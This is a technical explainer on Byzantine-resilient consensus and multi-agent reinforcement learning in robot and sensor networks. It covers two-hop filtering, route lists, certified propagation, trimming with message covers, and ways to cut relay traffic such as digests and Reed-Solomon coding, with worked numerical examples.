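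The version of that network with 96 links, in which every second layer has internal links, satisfies the condition for r = 3, but adding one link can break it. If an agent in layer 1 is linked to an agent in layer 10, the two have exactly one path between them, which falls in the gap. This could easily surprise designers, who usually expect more links to make a network more reliable. It is also awkward for moving robots, because the proofs require the condition to hold at every step.

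The gap is necessary only because agents do not know how many paths connect them. If A knew its neighbours' neighbours, as Yuan and Ishii assume, it could count its paths to E and ignore E whenever there were fewer than 2F + 1. If both agents' lists of neighbours' neighbours were correct, E could count the same paths and reach the same decision, so acceptance would be mutual without any condition on r′.

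The hub design avoids the problem because every pair of agents has at least r paths between them. All agents then accept one another's values, so with weights of 1/n each agent computes the exact average of the whole group at every step. Both papers use this design in their experiments, so they never test the condition on r′.

### Why the April version needs more copies

The two versions differ mainly in how much the attacker can do:

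| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked links per step | F in each round | F over both rounds |
| Effect of one attack | Can change the messages in both directions | Changes the message in one direction |
| Most false copies of one value at one receiver | 3F | F |
| Threshold | 3F + 1 | r − F |
| Network condition | (6F + 1, 0)-redundant | (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant, with r > 2F |
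| Numbers of paths ruled out for F = 1 | 1 to 6 | 1 and 2, if r = 3 |

An example with F = 1 shows where 3F comes from. Suppose two of A's neighbours, P and Q, are linked to each other but not to E. In round one, the attacker replaces both messages on the link P–Q with "35, labelled E". P and Q each hold this false value for E and forward it to A. In round two, the attacker moves to the link D–A and inserts a third copy of 35. A therefore needs a fourth matching copy to be sure that at least one is genuine.

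Up to 3F copies may also fail to arrive intact, so 6F + 1 paths are needed to leave 3F + 1 true copies. The condition r′ = 0 follows as before, because even one true copy could reach the threshold if the attacker added 3F more.

Before relaying, an agent in the April algorithm discards any value that carries its own label, and any values that share a label with another message it has received. This check does not expose the forgery on the link P–Q, because neither P nor Q receives messages from E directly. Agents would probably detect the forgery if, in round one, they rejected every message whose label did not match the neighbour that sent it. The attacker could then falsify E's value only on E's own links, so at most 2F copies could be false, and five paths would be enough for F = 1 instead of seven.

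### Assigning robots to tasks

The April experiment simulates ten robots that have to complete six tasks in order. Each task needs two robots, and the policy specifies which pair to send. If robots i and j attempt task x, they succeed with probability

|i − j| / (|i − j| + x),

and otherwise the team has to try again. Each deployment costs between 0 and 50, drawn at random for each pair and task, and only the robots concerned observe the cost. The discount factor is 0.9.

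The robots use a network with seven hubs, and the attacker controls one randomly chosen link in each round. In round one, the attacker replaces the message with a Q-value of 10,000 for robot 1, and in round two it inserts that value for every robot. Lee and Panagou compare their filter with QD-learning without attacks, which gives the correct answer, and with a version of Xie and colleagues' rule under attack. The network meets the requirements of both methods.

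| Task | Best pair | Pair found with the two-hop filter | Pair found by discarding extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 9 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 | 4 and 7 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 6 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 9 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 9 |

Agents probably made the four wrong choices because they discarded honest values. Only the robots in a pair know what it costs to send that pair, so their Q-values stand out from those of the rest of the team, and a rule that removes extremes tends to remove them. The false values probably had little effect. With costs of at most 50 and a discount factor of 0.9, no correct Q-value can exceed 500, so an agent that discards its highest input would discard the false value of 10,000 whenever it received it.

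The four wrong choices fit this explanation, because each time the method chose a pair that was more likely to succeed than the best pair. On the sixth task, robots 1 and 9 succeed four times in seven, and robots 3 and 4 only once in seven. Robots 3 and 4 can be the better choice only if they cost less than about 37 per cent as much per attempt as robots 1 and 9. The method apparently learned that robots 1 and 9 were likely to succeed but not how much they cost.

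The experiment therefore clearly shows that discarding extreme values can do harm when private information is concentrated in a few agents. It tests the two-hop filter less severely, because a single random link rarely produces the three matching false copies that the threshold allows for, and only the proof covers that case. The comparison also uses only one set of costs, and it records which pairs the robots chose but not how much worse the wrong choices would have been for the team.

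### Moving into a circle

In the September experiment, ten simulated robots have to spread out evenly on a circle around a landmark. Each can stay still or push itself in one of four directions, and its reward depends on its distance from an assigned place on the circle. The program assigns places to minimize the total distance. Each robot observes every robot's position and speed, but only its own reward.

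Lee and Panagou train for 10,000 episodes of 35 steps each and repeat the training with five random seeds. They test F = 1 with three hubs and F = 2 with five hubs, where the five-hub network has 35 of the 45 possible links. The attacker picks F random links of robot 1 and adds a positive amount to all the parameters sent over them. The amount is proportional to the parameters' usual size and never exceeds 1, so the false values stand out much less than the 10,000 in the April experiment.

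The comparison includes four other methods:

- ordinary actor-critic learning without attacks,
- the same method under attack,
- a method that discards the extreme values of each parameter separately,
- a method that combines this with a projection step, developed from *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021).

With the two-hop filter, the robots earn about as much reward under attack as they do without attacks, for both F = 1 and F = 2. The other three methods settle at visibly lower rewards under attack. This is stronger evidence than the April result because the comparison includes an unprotected method, two defences and several runs. The robots use small neural networks, although the proofs cover only weighted sums of fixed features. The filter does not depend on what the parameters mean, but the guarantee that learning converges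 does not extend to neural networks.

Discarding extremes does not always do this much harm. In *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested it on a task that only required evaluating a fixed policy, with ten agents, two of them malicious. Even under a strong attack, the method's error was close to that of plain averaging without attackers. The attackers were dishonest agents, which the two-hop filter is not claimed to handle.

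### If an agent is dishonest

Lee and Panagou exclude dishonest agents because of an impossibility proof by Hairi and colleagues, which compares two situations. Suppose ten agents always receive rewards of 1 to 10, respectively, and the honest agents want to know the average of the honest agents' rewards.

- If agent 1 is the Byzantine one, the correct answer is 6.
- If agent 10 is the Byzantine one, the correct answer is 5.

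In both situations the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm. Agents 2 to 9 receive the same messages in both, so they give the same answer and must be wrong in at least one. More relays cannot help, because the proof holds even if every agent is linked to every other.

The Byzantine agent in this proof does very little harm, since an average over all ten agents would be 5.5, only 0.5 away from either correct answer. The proof rules out an exact result but doesn't show how large the error has to be. In a second theorem, Hairi and colleagues show that some honest agents may have no influence on the result. If three of ten agents are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee that more than four of the seven honest agents influence it.

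Xie and colleagues prove a result that is more worrying for the two-hop filter. If an algorithm always finds the optimal policy when all agents are honest, a single dishonest agent can make the algorithm produce any result the agent wants without being detected. The April algorithm meets this condition, and the dishonest agent only has to lie about its own costs.

For example, a team of three has to choose between plans L and R:

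| Agent | Cost of L | Cost of R |
|---|---|---|
| First honest agent | 2 | 8 |
| Second honest agent | 4 | 9 |
| Dishonest agent, true cost | 9 | 1 |
| Total of the true costs | 15 | 18 |
| Dishonest agent, claimed cost | 23 | 4 |
| Total with the claimed costs | 29 | 21 |

L is the better plan for the team, but the lie makes R look better. The claimed costs cancel out those of the honest agents, so the difference between the two totals equals the dishonest agent's own difference of 8. The dishonest agent otherwise follows the algorithm, and all relays deliver its Q-values faithfully, so every copy matches and the filter accepts them. The agent needs to know the other agents' costs to tell this exact lie, but simply exaggerating the cost of L would also work here.

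A dishonest agent in a hub position can also make honest agents accept different values. Suppose there are three hubs, all linked to one another, and the threshold is 2. The dishonest hub sends 20 to one honest hub and 35 to the other. It then sends 20 directly to half of the ordinary agents and 35 to the rest. Each ordinary agent also receives one relayed copy of each number, so it accepts whichever number the dishonest hub sent it directly. Half of the ordinary agents then average with 20 and the rest with 35.

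Dishonest relays are much less of a problem. Like F attacked links, F dishonest relays can falsify at most F of a receiver's copies of an honest agent's value. Both lemmas therefore still hold for any two honest agents, even though the dishonest relays may alter far more than F messages in total. The filter depends on agents being honest about their own values, but not about the values they relay.

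Discarding extremes gives up the exact result, but it limits how far any F dishonest neighbours can move an honest agent's Q-values. A designer who trusts the agents but worries about the connections has good reason to prefer the two-hop filter. If an attacker might take over an agent, discarding extremes is safer because the error is bounded, while one dishonest agent can control the two-hop filter.

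If all agents are honest, they can protect their messages with a single shared key instead of comparing copies or using individual signatures, although blocked messages could still make acceptance one-sided. The two-hop filter is therefore most useful for trustworthy agents that have no practical way to use keys.

Filtering messages cannot remove one further risk in the September setting. Each robot chooses its own actions, so a dishonest one could report its parameters honestly and still block another robot's place on the circle. Earlier resilient methods assume that the dishonest agents' behaviour eventually settles down, so that the others can learn to work around it. Lee and Panagou can do without this assumption only because their attacker never controls a robot.

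## When two agents share too few neighbours

In many networks, some pairs of agents share fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours, and adding links may be expensive or physically impossible. Designers can keep the existing links if they accept longer delays, more traffic, some trusted equipment or a less exact result.

The cube of eight agents is a convenient test case. E, at one corner, has links to B, C and D. P has links to B and C, Q to B and D, and R to C and D. A, at the corner opposite E, has links to P, Q and R. P shares only two neighbours with E, and A shares none.

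### Recording the route

With Dolev's route lists, longer routes can make up for the missing relays. Agents forward each message to every neighbour not yet on its list, and a receiver accepts a message only after getting f + 1 matching copies whose lists share no names. If C drops its copy of E's reading, P still receives one through B and another over the route E–D–R–A–P.

The drawback is that every route produces its own message. On the cube, 111 routes start at E and visit no agent twice, so a single reading can cause 111 messages in a network with only twelve links. The number grows very quickly as agents and links are added. If every agent is linked to every other, any two agents have about 110,000 routes between them in a network of ten agents and about 17 quadrillion in a network of twenty.

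In *Multi-hop Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Honest Dealer Made Practical*, Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil reduce this traffic with five changes:

1. An agent that receives the value directly from the origin accepts it at once.
2. An agent that has accepted the value passes it on with an empty list, as if it were the origin.
3. Agents send nothing more to neighbours that have already accepted.
4. An agent that receives an empty list from a neighbour ignores all longer lists containing that neighbour's name.
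5. After accepting the value and passing it on once, an agent stops sending.

If every agent on the cube is honest, B, C and D now accept E's reading in round one, P, Q and R accept it in round two, and A accepts it in round three. This takes twelve messages, one per link, instead of 111.

A faulty agent could still flood the network with invented lists. Agents therefore send at most f + 1 messages over each link per round, starting with the shortest lists. (Choosing lists at random caused long delays on one of the network layouts.)

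Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil simulated networks of 100, 150 and 200 agents in four layouts, with as many faulty agents as the connectivity allowed. When the faulty agents stayed silent, the number of messages was at most about n², or roughly 10,000 for 100 agents and 40,000 for 200. Faulty agents that knew the value in advance and sent invented lists from the start increased the traffic noticeably, but the total stayed near n². The changes helped less in a wheel with several linked hubs when all the faulty agents were hubs.

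No one has yet proved that the numbers will stay this low, and checking the lists can still take exponential time. The figures also cover only one value from one origin. If 200 agents each sent a new value at every step of a consensus process, 40,000 messages per value would add up to eight million per step.

### Vouching for a value

With these changes, the lists matter only where an agent cannot yet accept the value. Certified propagation uses no lists. The origin's neighbours accept the value directly. Every other agent accepts it once f + 1 neighbours have vouched for it, and then vouches for it in turn.

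If the origin is honest and no honest agent has more than f faulty neighbours, no honest agent can accept a false value. The first to do so would need f + 1 neighbours to vouch for it. At least one of them would be honest and would have accepted the false value earlier, which is a contradiction.

The method works well in the network with ten layers of three agents. Suppose E is in layer 1 and f is 1. The agents in layer 2 hear E directly. Each agent in layer 3 has three neighbours in layer 2, and at most one of them is faulty, so at least two vouch for E's reading. The reading moves up one layer per round and reaches layer 10 in round nine, although E has no common neighbours with anyone beyond layer 3. Each agent needs to send only one short message per link.

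On the cube, one silent agent can stop the process. If D is silent, P hears from B and C and accepts E's reading. Q hears only from B, R only from C, and A only from P. Each of these three needs a second neighbour to confirm the reading, but its remaining honest neighbours are also waiting.

Route lists would break this deadlock. Q cannot vouch for the reading, but it can forward the reading to A with the list "B, Q". A has also received the reading from P, which is not on that list, so A accepts it in round three. Q and R accept it from A one round later.

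Yuan and Ishii (2025), in *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries*, give a condition equivalent to the exact one for certified propagation. After any permitted set of faulty agents is removed, every group of remaining agents that cannot hear the origin directly must include one with at least f + 1 neighbours outside the group. With D removed from the cube, each agent in the group of Q, R and A has only one neighbour outside it.

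A highly connected network can still deadlock. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil describe 21 agents in seven groups of three, arranged in a circle, with each agent linked to everyone in the two adjacent groups. The network is 6-connected, more than enough to tolerate two faulty agents. But if one agent on each side of the origin is faulty, only two honest agents on each side hear the origin directly, and agents in the next group need three neighbours to confirm the value. Certified propagation would stop, leaving twelve agents without the value. With route lists, copies travelling in both directions meet on the far side of the circle, and the agents there can accept the value.

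### Placing trust at chosen points

A few agents known to be honest can replace many links, because receivers can ignore these agents when checking whether routes overlap, as in *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models*.

With one trusted hub, 30 agents need 29 links, compared with 81 with three ordinary hubs. The trusted-hub design also works however many of the other agents are faulty. However, an attacker who takes over the trusted hub can make every agent accept any value, whereas with three ordinary hubs the attacker would have to take over two.

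How much a trusted agent helps depends on its position in the network. If agents on the cube accepted a value from B alone, D's silence would no longer cause a deadlock for E's readings. P and Q would accept them from B, A would accept them from P and Q, and R would accept them from C and A. But if E were silent and the reading came from C, trusting B would make no difference, because B would hear from only one neighbour.

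To check a placement of trusted agents, the designer removes them from the network map and adds a link between any two remaining agents that the trusted agents connected. The designer then checks whether the new network has enough separate paths. Trusted relays still stay on the lists that agents forward, because the lists also keep agents from sending a message back to where it has already been.

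The same paper's DualRC protocol, which combines route lists with signatures, can also use a trusted component, such as a protected area of a processor, inside an otherwise untrusted agent. If this component receives f + 1 signed lists that share no relays, it checks them and signs the value. Other agents that can check signatures may then rely on this signature instead of comparing the lists again.

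One example network has 30 agents:

| | Can sign | Cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 5 | 5 |
| Not trusted | 10 | 10 |

DualRC is the only protocol in the comparison that guarantees delivery between all honest agents in this network. It requires every agent to know which others are trusted and which can sign, so the designer has to set this up before deployment.

### Discarding what a few agents could have forged

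Agents that only need to agree on some reasonable value can accept unconfirmed values and discard the extremes. Without relays, each agent discards up to f values above its own and up to f below. Discarding only that many is unsafe with relays, because one faulty agent can send a false value of its own and also falsify every value it relays.

*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) solves this problem with message covers, an idea from *Reaching Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Su and Vaidya, 2014). A set of agents covers a group of messages if every message in the group came from or passed through at least one agent in the set. The smallest cover is therefore the smallest set of agents that could have forged the whole group.

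At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It collects direct and relayed values, each with its route.
2. It discards values above its own, starting with the highest, for as long as some set of f agents could have forged everything discarded so far.
3. It does the same with the values below its own, starting with the lowest.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

In an example with f = 1, agent 1 holds 2 and has links to agents 2, 3 and 5. Agent 4 holds 8 and can reach agent 1 only through these three. Agent 3 is malicious and replaces everything with 100. Agent 1 receives:

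| Value | Origin | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Agent 3 | None |
| 100 | Agent 4 | Agent 3 |
| 10 | Agent 5 | None |
| 8 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
| 8 | Agent 4 | Agent 2 |
| 4 | Agent 2 | None |

Agent 3 could have forged both values of 100, so agent 1 discards them. It keeps the 10, because discarding that value would mean suspecting agent 5 too. The remaining values, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 10, average 6.4. If agent 1 had discarded only the single highest value, one 100 would have remained and the average would have been 22.

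Finding the smallest cover may be difficult. Su and Vaidya write that an agent can do it in polynomial time by finding a minimum cut in a network, while Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil know only of methods that take exponential time. Converting the problem to a minimum cut does not seem to work for every selection of messages. Suppose A receives X's value through Y and Y's value through X. Either X or Y could have forged both messages, so the smallest cover is one agent, but the links the messages used also form two separate routes, so the minimum cut is two. The difficulty hardly matters for small f, because a message with one relay has only two possible forgers. An agent can therefore search for a cover of f agents by trying at most 2ᶠ combinations, or eight for f = 3.

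Agents can sometimes reach consensus by trimming when they cannot learn each other's values by matching copies. In a ring of four, one faulty agent can prevent the two agents next to it from learning each other's values. Yuan and Ishii simulated such a ring with starting values of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The agent that started at 1 was malicious, kept changing its own value and falsified the values it relayed. The other three failed to agree when they used only direct values, but succeeded when they also used relayed ones.

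The result is less exact than with matching copies. The only guarantee is that the honest agents will agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values, here 2 and 6. They may discard honest values, which can bias learning. A value that arrives over several routes also counts several times in the average.

Relayed values also arrive later than direct ones. If agents do not wait for them, a malicious agent that keeps changing its value can make its neighbours use different old values at the same time. This gives it almost the same power as a Byzantine agent, so the guarantee for delayed messages requires a better-connected network.

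### How relay depth lowers the requirement

Papers on trimming call direct messages one-hop communication, so two-hop communication allows one relay. Su and Vaidya proved exactly which networks allow honest agents to reach consensus for any maximum number of hops, l, when up to f agents are Byzantine. Their condition must hold for every way of removing up to f agents and choosing two separate groups from the rest. In at least one group, some agent must receive values from outside the group over routes of at most l links, and cutting all these routes must require removing at least f + 1 more agents.

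Their smallest example has five agents. W, X, Y and Z form a ring, and a hub has links to all four. Suppose W and X hold 20, Y and Z hold 35, and the hub is faulty and sends each ring agent the value that agent already holds. X then receives 20 from W, 20 from the hub and 35 from Y. Since Y could be faulty, X discards the 35 and stays at 20. The other three ring agents keep their values for the same reason. If messages can be relayed once, X also receives Z's 35 through W. No single agent could have forged both this message and Y's, so X has to keep a 35, and its value rises.

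Su and Vaidya also prove that, however far messages can travel, every agent still needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours and the network needs at least 3f + 1 agents. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* notes that if routes can have any length and all links work both ways, the requirement falls to the classic one of more than 3f agents and (2f + 1)-connectivity. If the faulty agents are malicious rather than Byzantine, 2f neighbours per agent can be enough.

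How much depth a network needs depends on its shape:

| Network | Faulty agents | Hops needed for consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 4 | 1 malicious | 2 |
| Ring of 8 | 1 malicious | 4 |
| Two groups of 6, with all links between the groups | 3 malicious | 2 |
| Ring of 4 with a hub | 1 Byzantine | 2 |
| Ring of 29 with a hub | 1 Byzantine | 8 |

For the network in the last row, some messages must travel over 27 links to guarantee that every agent learns every other agent's value. Consensus by trimming requires messages to travel over only eight, because information can spread through repeated averaging.

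The third row comes from a 2025 simulation in which 12 agents reach consensus only if they relay values. The honest agents start with whole numbers between 0 and 15, and the three malicious agents keep changing both their own values and the values they relay.

Without relaying, honest agents can get stuck at different values. Suppose three agents in each group hold 0 and the other three hold 15, and the three agents holding 0 in one group are malicious. Every honest agent receives three 0s and three 15s directly. With f = 3, it discards the three values that differ from its own, so no honest agent changes its value.

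With relays, the agents at 15 also receive 0s through neighbours that hold 15 themselves. The smallest cover of these messages and the 0s received directly has six agents, so the agents at 15 cannot discard all the 0s and must lower their values. If the malicious agents claimed 15 instead, the honest agents at 0 would receive six 15s and raise their values. The malicious agents cannot keep both groups from changing their values because they have to send everyone the same value.

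The agents in this simulation round each average up or down at random. If they always rounded up, an agent at 15 could keep calculating an average of 14.8 and rounding it back to 15. With random rounding, the honest agents eventually reach the same whole number with probability 1.

A second relay often adds little. Yuan and Ishii also tested trimming on 100 sensors in a square grid, with up to 11 malicious sensors and 50 runs for each setting. Allowing one relay clearly raised the success rate, especially with short radio ranges and no more than six malicious sensors. Allowing two made little further difference, probably because the number of neighbours had become the limiting factor. A run counted as successful only if the honest sensors were within 1 of each other by step 70, so part of the improvement may come from faster convergence.

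### Following a moving value

Trimming normally lets agents settle on a value of their own, but a group of drones may have to follow a leader whose position keeps changing. Yuan and Ishii (2025) adapt trimming to this task. They assume that the leader is honest, that its direct neighbours know who it is, and that all followers know its maximum speed.

The leader's neighbours use its value directly. The other followers trim the values they receive over up to l hops and move towards those that remain, faster when the difference is larger. Each follower also adds a push that is stronger than the leader's maximum speed, because otherwise it would always lag behind. The push weakens once the difference falls below a small margin ε.

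The honest followers are guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the leader if and only if the network meets the condition for certified propagation, with separate routes of up to l hops in place of direct links. One example network for two Byzantine followers meets this condition with l = 3. It has 33 links, some of them two-way, while an earlier method without relays would need at least 55 one-way links.

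Tracking is only approximate. If m honest followers cannot hear the leader directly, and the steps are short enough, the guaranteed limit on the error is

ε(1! + 2! + … + m!) + ε.

With ε = 0.1, the error limit is 1 for three such followers and about 87 for six. Yuan and Ishii consider this limit conservative, and relays should reduce the actual error because the error builds up over fewer layers of followers. A follower that shares 2f + 1 neighbours with the leader could learn the leader's exact position by matching copies, with a delay of two rounds.

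## What checking costs and how to pay less

Comparing copies takes far more traffic than exchanging values directly. In the first round of the two-round routine, an agent with d neighbours sends its own value to each of them, which makes d copies. In the second round, it forwards the d values it received to each neighbour, which makes d² copies. Lee and Panagou give the same count for their filter and leave reducing this traffic to future work.

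### Counting the copies

The total for a network is the sum of d² over all agents. For the three example networks with 30 agents, it is:

- ten layers: 6 × 3² + 24 × 6² = 918
- three hubs: 3 × 27² + 27 × 3² = 2,430
- complete network: 30 × 29² = 25,230

| | Three hubs | Ten layers | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 81 | 81 | 435 |
| Values sent in round one | 162 | 162 | 870 |
| Copies forwarded in round two | 2,430 | 918 | 25,230 |
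| Most copies forwarded by one agent | 729 | 36 | 841 |
| Most copies in one message | 27 | 6 | 29 |

The hub network and the layered network have the same number of links and the same traffic in round one, but the hub network needs more than two and a half times as many copies in round two. Every agent in the hub network receives 81 copies, but the three hubs send 90 per cent of them, 729 each, while an ordinary agent sends nine. If the hubs are battery-powered sensors like the others, their batteries will run down long before the rest.

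The gap widens as the network grows. With 300 agents, three hubs lead to 267,300 copies per step and layers of three lead to 10,638. But the hub network uses fewer copies for each value checked. With 30 agents, it lets 354 unlinked pairs check each other's values, compared with 102 in the layered network, so it uses about 3.4 copies for each value an agent learns this way, compared with 4.5.

Over radio, one transmission reaches all neighbours, so each agent sends its list of d values only once. Both networks then need only 162 transmitted values in round two, though a hub still has to transmit 27 of them.

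Each agent receives its own value back from every neighbour. These copies are of little use unless faulty agents can only broadcast, in which case they let an origin notice that a relay has changed its value. Leaving them out would save 162 copies in either network. In the complete network, relaying is unnecessary if only agents can be faulty, because every agent hears every other agent directly. If an attacker can alter messages on links, the relays are needed, and so are the extra links among the hubs and within the layers. The extra links raise the totals to 2,766 and 1,302 copies.

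The size of each copy matters as much as the number of copies. In Lee and Panagou's Q-learning algorithm, each copy is a single number, the Q-value for the situation and action that have just occurred. If agents instead averaged all 10,000 parameters of a neural network, 2,430 copies would contain 24.3 million numbers per step.

### What extra relays buy

The rule of 2f + 1 paths gives certainty for up to f faults and promises nothing beyond that. If relays fail at random, a designer can instead calculate how much each additional pair of relays helps. Suppose each relay is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Most of three relays are bad if exactly two are bad or all three are:

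3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

With five relays, at least three must be bad:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86 per cent.

With seven relays, at least four must be bad:

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ = 0.00273, or 0.27 per cent.

(The whole numbers count the ways of choosing the bad relays. For example, there are ten ways to choose three out of five.)

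Each additional pair of relays therefore cuts the risk to about a third of its previous value. Using more reliable relays helps much more. If each relay is bad only 1 per cent of the time, three relays bring the risk down to 0.03 per cent, about a ninth of the risk with seven of the less reliable ones. If each relay is bad 40 per cent of the time, going from three relays to five only reduces the risk from 35 to 32 per cent.

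These figures are the chance that A fails to get the true reading. A accepts a false reading only if enough bad relays deliver the same wrong number, which is unlikely for random errors but easy for an attacker. With four relays and a threshold of 3, A fails to get the true reading 5.2 per cent of the time, more often than with three relays. But A could accept a false reading only if three or more relays were bad, and the chance of that is 0.37 per cent.

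A small risk adds up over a long consensus process. If relay failures at each step are independent of earlier steps, the chance that most relays fail in the same step at least once in 100 steps is 94 per cent with three relays, 58 per cent with five and 24 per cent with seven. All of this assumes that relays fail independently of each other, but those that share a manufacturer or a power supply may fail together.

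### Asking a few relays first

A does not always need all 2f + 1 copies. It can request copies from f + 1 relays first, and from the other f only if the first copies disagree. If the first f + 1 copies match, they are a majority of 2f + 1, so the remaining copies could not change the result. The method therefore has the same chance of error as a full vote.

With relays that are bad 10 per cent of the time, the average number of copies is at most:

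| Relays available | Chance that most are bad | Copies in a full vote | Average copies in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 3 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5 | 3.54 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 7 | 5.03 |

With three relays, at least one of the first two is bad 19 per cent of the time, so A needs 2.19 copies on average. Querying five relays in two stages needs only slightly more copies on average than querying three at once, and carries less than a third of the risk.

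The drawback is delay, because a disagreement adds one round for A's request and another for the answers, and relays have to keep the old values until then. In a consensus process with a common timetable, all agents have to wait if any of them needs the second stage. With hundreds of pairs checking each other, this wait may occur at almost every step unless faults are rare.

The method also assumes that faults do not move between stages. If an attacker can corrupt f copies in the first stage and f others in the second, up to 2f of the 2f + 1 copies may be false. Even a stationary attacker can force A to use the second stage every time with one faulty relay among the first f + 1. A can respond by remembering which relay was outvoted and starting with others next time.

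Censor-Hillel, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Two for One, One for All*, use more than two stages in a complete network where agents can crash but cannot send false values. The agents store their data in coded form across the network, so an agent can recover an item by asking a few others. If some of them crash before answering, the agent makes two new attempts with other agents, then four, and so on. An attacker has to crash more and more agents to keep blocking one item, so it runs out of permitted crashes after a logarithmic number of doublings.

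The network can then run any T-round algorithm in T²n^o(1) rounds, even if the attacker crashes any fixed share of the agents below 100 per cent. (n^o(1) grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.) This relies on every agent seeing which others have crashed, so that it can choose helpers that are still working. But agents can't tell a relay that alters values from an honest one until a comparison exposes it.

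### One full copy and several digests

If values are long, A can get the full value from one relay and a digest from each of the other 2f. A digest, or hash, is a short string that anyone can calculate from the value. A calculates the digest of the full copy and compares it with the digests it received. If at least f match, f + 1 relays agree, and A accepts the value.

If at most one copy may be false, sending 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each as three full copies takes 960,000 bits. Sending one full copy and two 256-bit digests takes 320,512 bits, about a third as many. For a 16-bit temperature reading, three full copies take fewer bits because each digest is much longer than the reading.

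The relays can calculate the digests themselves, because E's neighbours already receive its full value in round one to use in their own averages. Only round two changes, and most of the traffic is in that round.

If the relay with the full copy is faulty, A still learns the true digest from the majority, but it has to request the value from another relay. Each false copy exposes one faulty relay, so A needs at most f + 1 full copies if the faults do not move. An attacker that can move to a different link every round could prevent A from getting the true value by altering each full copy on its way to A, though it could not make A accept a false one.

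Digests need no keys, but they bring back a cryptographic assumption. Many long values have the same digest, so the method is safe only if the attacker has too little computing power to find a second value that matches.

The check values in Desmedt and Wang's protocols avoid this assumption because they depend on a secret key sent over another path. The key consists of two random numbers a and b, and the check value for a message M is aM + b, with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. With M = 20, a = 3, b = 5 and the prime 101, the check value is 65. A relay that changes the message to 35 would have to change the check value to 9, because 3 × 35 + 5 = 110, which wraps around to 9, but without the key it can only guess that value. In this form the check value is as long as the message, so it saves nothing, but the origin can divide a long message into blocks and calculate one short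 check value for all of them.

### Splitting the value into coded parts

Spare paths make it possible to send only part of the value over each one. Suppose E's value consists of three numbers, 2, 5 and 1, and five relays connect E with A. The three numbers define the curve

p(x) = 2 + 5x + x².

Relays 1 to 5 should deliver p(1) = 8, p(2) = 16, p(3) = 26, p(4) = 38 and p(5) = 52. If relay 3 is faulty and delivers 30 instead, A looks for a curve of this type that passes through at least four of the five points it received. The true curve passes through the four correct points. Any other curve of this type shares at most two points with the true curve, so it passes through at most two correct points and the false one, three in all. A therefore recovers 2, 5 and 1.

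This is a Reed–Solomon code, named after the two mathematicians who invented it. Srinathan, Narayanan and Rangan (2004), in *Optimal Perfectly Secure Message Transmission*, use it in general form. With s paths and at most f false parts, each part needs to contain only 1/(s − 2f) of the value, so the total traffic is s/(s − 2f) times the length of the value:

| Paths | 1 false part | 2 false parts | 3 false parts |
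|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – | – |
| 5 | 1.67 | 5 | – |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.33 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

In the example, delivering three numbers took five over the last links, or 1.67 times the value, while three plain copies would have taken nine. With exactly 2f + 1 paths, each part is as long as the whole value, and the code is the same as plain copying. Coding therefore saves nothing for most pairs in the ten layers and the three hubs, because those pairs have exactly three relays. It saves the most in the complete network, where each of the 870 sender–receiver combinations has 28 relays and coded parts reduce round-two traffic from tens of thousands of values to the equivalent of about 937.

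Relays need little coordination for this, because a relay that knows E's full value can calculate its own point on the curve from its index number. Srinathan and colleagues point out that any selection of points from a Reed–Solomon code is itself a valid, shorter code. Different receivers can therefore use whichever relays they share with E, but the size of the parts has to suit the receiver with the fewest relays.

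The value must be long enough to divide into parts. The code needs a different point for each path, so each part must have at least as many possible values as there are paths. With 28 paths, each part needs at least five bits, so a value split into 26 parts needs at least 130 bits. Agents with shorter values could collect several and encode them together.

If the faults stay on the same paths, identifying those paths reduces the traffic further, because A can ignore them. With five paths and two unknown faults, the traffic is five times the size of the value. Once A and E have identified one faulty path, four paths remain with one unknown fault, and the traffic falls to twice the size of the value. After they identify the other, the three honest paths can each carry a third of the value.

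Digests and codes also work well together. *Near-Optimal Communication Byzantine Reliable Broadcast under a Message Adversary* (2023) has agents send a short commitment to the whole message, one coded fragment, and a proof that the fragment belongs to that message. The fragments shrink in proportion to the number of agents. Agents can recognise and discard false fragments, so an altered fragment does no more harm than a lost one. With relays, this method would let each part contain 1/(s − f) of the value. Three paths could then withstand one fault while carrying 1.5 times the length of the value in total, plus the commitments and proofs. The commitment itself still needs protection, for instance by sending it over every path and taking a majority.

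### Choosing relays at random

Where two agents share many neighbours, A could ask a few of them at random. Suppose 28 relays are available and three are faulty. Certainty requires seven copies. If A picks three relays at random, the chance that at least two are faulty is

(3 × 25 + 1) / 3,276 = 2.3 per cent.

There are 3,276 ways to pick three relays out of 28. With five random relays, the chance that most are faulty is 0.3 per cent. Choosing again at every step also keeps A from repeatedly using the same bad selection.

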